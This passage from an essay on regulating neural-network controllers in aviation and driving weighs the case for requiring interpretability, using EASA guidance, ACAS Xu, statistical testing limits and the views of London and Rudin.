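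Another objection is that networks are held to a double standard. Ordinary flight software has never passed a three-billion-hour test, and regulators approve it based on how people wrote and checked it. They could approve networks the same way. Zietsman describes ED-324 as an attempt at this, in which developers trace the data and the model rather than lines of code, and show that the operational design domain, rather than the set of requirements, is complete.

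This may work, but the comparison with ordinary software is weaker than it looks. Tracing a line of code to a requirement tells a reviewer what the line is for, whereas tracing a network to its training data tells them where its behaviour came from but not what the behaviour is. Conventional software has also been in service for decades.

Critics of the premise about proofs reply that engineers can state more properties to prove. For ACAS Xu, they can also check a network against the table at every grid point, which leaves only the network's behaviour between those points and mistakes in the table unchecked. Understanding a mechanism has a similar limit, since the person examining it still has to know what the right behaviour is.

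An engineer who can see how a network works can recognise a fault that nobody thought of in advance. Suppose a network that finds runways in camera images has learned to look for dark tyre marks. It passes every test on runways in use, and a correct proof shows that small changes to the image do not affect the result, but nobody specified that it must work without tyre marks. An engineer who discovers what the network responds to will see that it may miss a newly surfaced runway, and can test that. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanations are useful in certification mainly because they can show whether a model depends on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations.

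The premise about backups applies where the monitor also needs image recognition, but not to a rover with an independent laser-triggered stop. Where it applies, understanding both networks would help. Engineers who knew that both networks locate the lane by its painted markings could predict that snow would make both fail at once.

EASA's framework, by contrast, uses backups to make up for a limited understanding of the network. It has a separate part on risk mitigation for cases where developers cannot open the "black box" far enough. This is sensible for the rover but much less so for two networks that depend on the same lane markings, because developers would need the missing understanding to tell whether the protection works.

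### Predicting untested cases

Engineers in high-reliability fields have long distrusted success that nobody can explain. The physicist Richard Feynman gave an example in an appendix to the official report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and managers accepted the erosion because those flights returned safely. On one flight it had reached a third of the seal's radius, which they described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode, so any erosion meant something was wrong. NASA's model of the erosion was a curve fitted to data without any physical understanding of the process.

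Twenty-four flights had succeeded before the accident. By the 3/n rule, that record supported a claim of a loss rate below one in eight flights.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that demonstrated results can be enough to justify using a system that no one can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Theories about why a treatment works are often incomplete or wrong. London wants regulators to ask for proven accuracy and reliability in a well-defined task, and warns that putting explainability ahead of accuracy could harm patients.

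London's position is convincing where failures are frequent enough to measure. A trial of 10,000 patients with no serious harm supports a claim that the rate of serious harm is below 3 in 10,000, which may be acceptable for a drug that treats a grave illness. The advice to rely on demonstrated results doesn't work for an airliner because, by the first premise, nobody can demonstrate them. The medical examples do show that a plausible account of a mechanism is weak evidence until someone has tested its predictions.

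Partial understanding could still save a great deal of testing. Take again the engineers who are 90% sure that their controller never fails, and who by conservative Bayesian inference need 39 million failure-free hours to bring the expected failure rate down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose they first study how the controller works. The study would catch a share c of dangerous faults, and it never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the controller is faulty falls from 10% to:

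0.1(1 − c) / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − c))

| Share of faults the study would catch | Confidence after it finds nothing | Failure-free hours still needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 39 million |
| 20% | 91.8% | 32 million |
| 50% | 94.7% | 20 million |
| 90% | 98.9% | 4 million |

An interpretability study that catches 90% of faults replaces about 35 million hours of testing, while one that catches 20% replaces only about 7 million. The case for a requirement therefore depends heavily on c, the share of faults caught, but there is little evidence about its value. The experiments on whether explanations help people find faults used simple games and simulated cars. The share is probably lower for very rare faults, which matter most here.

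Whether interpretability should be required also depends on the type of explanation. Zhang and Li concluded that explaining individual decisions does not help to assure safety. An explanation of one advisory covers one situation, but a safety case is a claim about every situation the controller may meet. This criticism applies to the methods EASA gives as suitable examples for explaining a single output, which include saliency maps and local approximations. EASA calls its list illustrative and also names methods that describe a whole network, such as finding the inputs to which a neuron responds most strongly.

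Zhang and Li's conclusion is right about approval before use, but it does not apply to an accident investigation, which has to explain a single decision. Local explanations can also give an engineer a hypothesis about the whole network, for example if the explanations of a hundred wrong advisories all point to the intruder's angle.

### Explanations that persuade

A bad explanation can be worse than none, because people may trust a system more when it gives reasons, even wrong ones. In two of the experiments on simulated agents, explanations raised people's trust or confidence without good grounds.

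The harm can be hard to see in overall results. Suppose a system gives a pilot 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice the pilot rejects | 20 | 2 |
| Bad advice the pilot accepts | 5 | 9 |
| Right decisions in total | 975 | 989 |

With the explanations, the pilot makes more right decisions, and probably likes the explanations too. But the pilot also accepts nearly twice as much bad advice. If accepting bad advice can cause a collision while rejecting good advice only wastes fuel, the explanations have made flying more dangerous.

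EASA partly recognizes this. It notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust, and it would make applicants responsible for the validity of each explanation. A stronger safeguard would be to give operators wrong advice in a simulator, with and without explanations, and measure only how much of the wrong advice they accept.

The worry about trust applies mainly to operators, who have seconds to decide and cannot check the explanations they read. Developers can test explanations against the network repeatedly, but they can still accept a wrong one, especially when they face a deadline and hoped for that explanation.

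### Whether engineers can gain the understanding

For large networks, the premise that engineers can gain this understanding is the weakest of the five. EASA describes explanation methods as a key area of current research and expects good practice to emerge later. If regulators required full understanding today, most networks that process camera images would fail to meet the requirement.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them are unreliable. She points out that if an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

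Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. Where the inputs have clear meanings, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules about age and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. More generally, if the data allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one is likely to be simple.

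Work on controllers gives this view some support, because a tiny decision tree could balance a pole on a cart, although harder tasks needed much larger trees. The decision diagrams that Boniol and colleagues built for ACAS Xu were huge, but they were required to match the table exactly. This result does not rule out that a much smaller set of rules could prevent just as many collisions while disagreeing with the table in many states.

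Rudin's position is harder to defend for images. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with examples from the training data, so a person can see which examples determined the result. But a trained network still computes how similar two parts are, and it may rate them as similar for a reason a person looking at them would not guess.

Requiring interpretability could make interpretable controllers more feasible. Developers have little reason to look for them now, but they would have one if they knew that regulators would refuse opaque controllers. However, a requirement that nobody can meet is in effect a ban on neural-network controllers, and a regulator who imposes one should say so openly.

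### From useful to compulsory

Even when a controller can be understood and understanding it is useful, requiring interpretability could do harm if it excludes a safer controller. Suppose an opaque driving system has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and an interpretable one has 1.0. In a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, requiring the interpretable system would cause 30 more injury crashes a year.

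Supporters of the requirement can answer that the opaque system may have hidden faults. This answer is stronger for rare failures than for frequent ones. Faults that cause 30 crashes a year would show up in the fleet's record, so measured rates should decide for harms of that frequency. For airliners, two controllers that have each flown a million hours without an accident look the same in the record, even if one will fail once in ten million hours. A difference in how well people understand them may then be the best information available.

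*Explainable AI* raises a related objection, that nobody would need to understand a perfect model because it would never fail. This is true, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to find out whether a model is perfect.

Authorities license human pilots on the basis of tests and supervised experience, although nobody can read a pilot's brain either. The comparison with networks is fair up to a point, but examiners know a great deal about how people generalise. A pilot who has landed in ten different crosswinds will probably manage an eleventh, whereas a network may fail in it for a reason no examiner would expect. A flaw in a network is also present in every aircraft that carries it, while pilots differ from one another.

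There remains the problem of enforcement. If applicants can satisfy the rule by submitting heat maps, they will produce heat maps. One remedy is to examine the understanding directly:

1. The authority picks states at random from those where mistakes are dangerous, such as encounters in which ACAS Xu advises a turn.
2. The applicant's engineers predict the command in each state from their explanation, without running the network.
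3. The authority runs the network and compares.

If the engineers get 300 predictions right in a row, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the explanation is right in at least 99% of such states. The examination would quickly expose an empty explanation, but it does not come close to establishing a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Passing it therefore shows that the engineers understand the controller well enough to guide testing, but not well enough to replace it.

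Authorities can also check explanations against physics, as *Explainable AI* proposes. If engineers say that a controller's response to speed damps the vehicle's motion, authorities can check this from the controller's local gains.

### Three kinds of duty

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, comes close to demanding a blanket interpretability requirement. It says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that black-box systems are unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions.

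EASA prefers to scale its demands to the risk. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) wrote that the effort should match both the danger and how much people rely on the system, and that the level of explanation should suit the context.

A regulator could also require interpretability only where the applicant has no other evidence that serves the same purpose. EASA already applies this reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

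The three duties would treat the same controllers differently:

| Controller | Blanket duty | Duty scaled to risk | Duty unless other evidence suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rover with an independent laser-triggered stop | Explain the network | Explain little | Exempt, if the stop always works in time |
| Network that advises pilots on cruising altitude | Explain the network | Explain little | Exempt, if the pilot can safely ignore the advice |
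| ACAS Xu network with a table of exceptions | Explain the network | Explain in depth | Exempt at the grid points, but not between them |
| Car driven by one large camera network | Probably refused | Explain in depth, or refused | Driving record for injuries, further evidence for deaths |

Requiring every controller to be interpretable is the easiest rule to state and the hardest to evade, and it gives developers the strongest reason to look for interpretable designs. But it also requires work on the rover, where a mistake by the network cannot cause a collision. Because one standard has to fit every system, the authority must set it either low enough for nearly all networks to pass or high enough to exclude most of them.

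Scaling the duty to explain with risk avoids wasted effort, but the most dangerous uses often involve cameras and large networks, which are usually the least understood. For these uses, the duty works like a ban until researchers can explain the networks, much like EASA's present limit at level C. Such a ban is defensible for airliners, where existing systems are very safe. It is harder to defend for cars, because human drivers kill many people and delaying automation also leads to deaths.

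Accepting other evidence fits the argument best, because the argument's premises about tests, proofs and backups are each true of some systems and false of others. Where one of them is false, as for the rover, the case for compulsory understanding disappears. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on judgement. Applicants will offer the evidence that is easiest for them to produce, and the same mistake may affect several pieces of it. For example, a simulator that leaves out turning intruders would undermine both the simulated test results and any backup that engineers tuned in that simulator. The authority would need staff who can spot such problems, and applicants should have to state which possible failures each piece of evidence rules out.

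Rudin suggests two further rules about the choice of model. The stricter one would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would only require developers of an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are. Either could accompany any of the three duties, and the milder one would take little work. For ACAS Xu, the developer would search for a short set of decision rules and test it in the same simulated encounters as the networks. A developer who wants to sell the network has little reason to search hard, so the authority might do better to publish the simulator and let others try.
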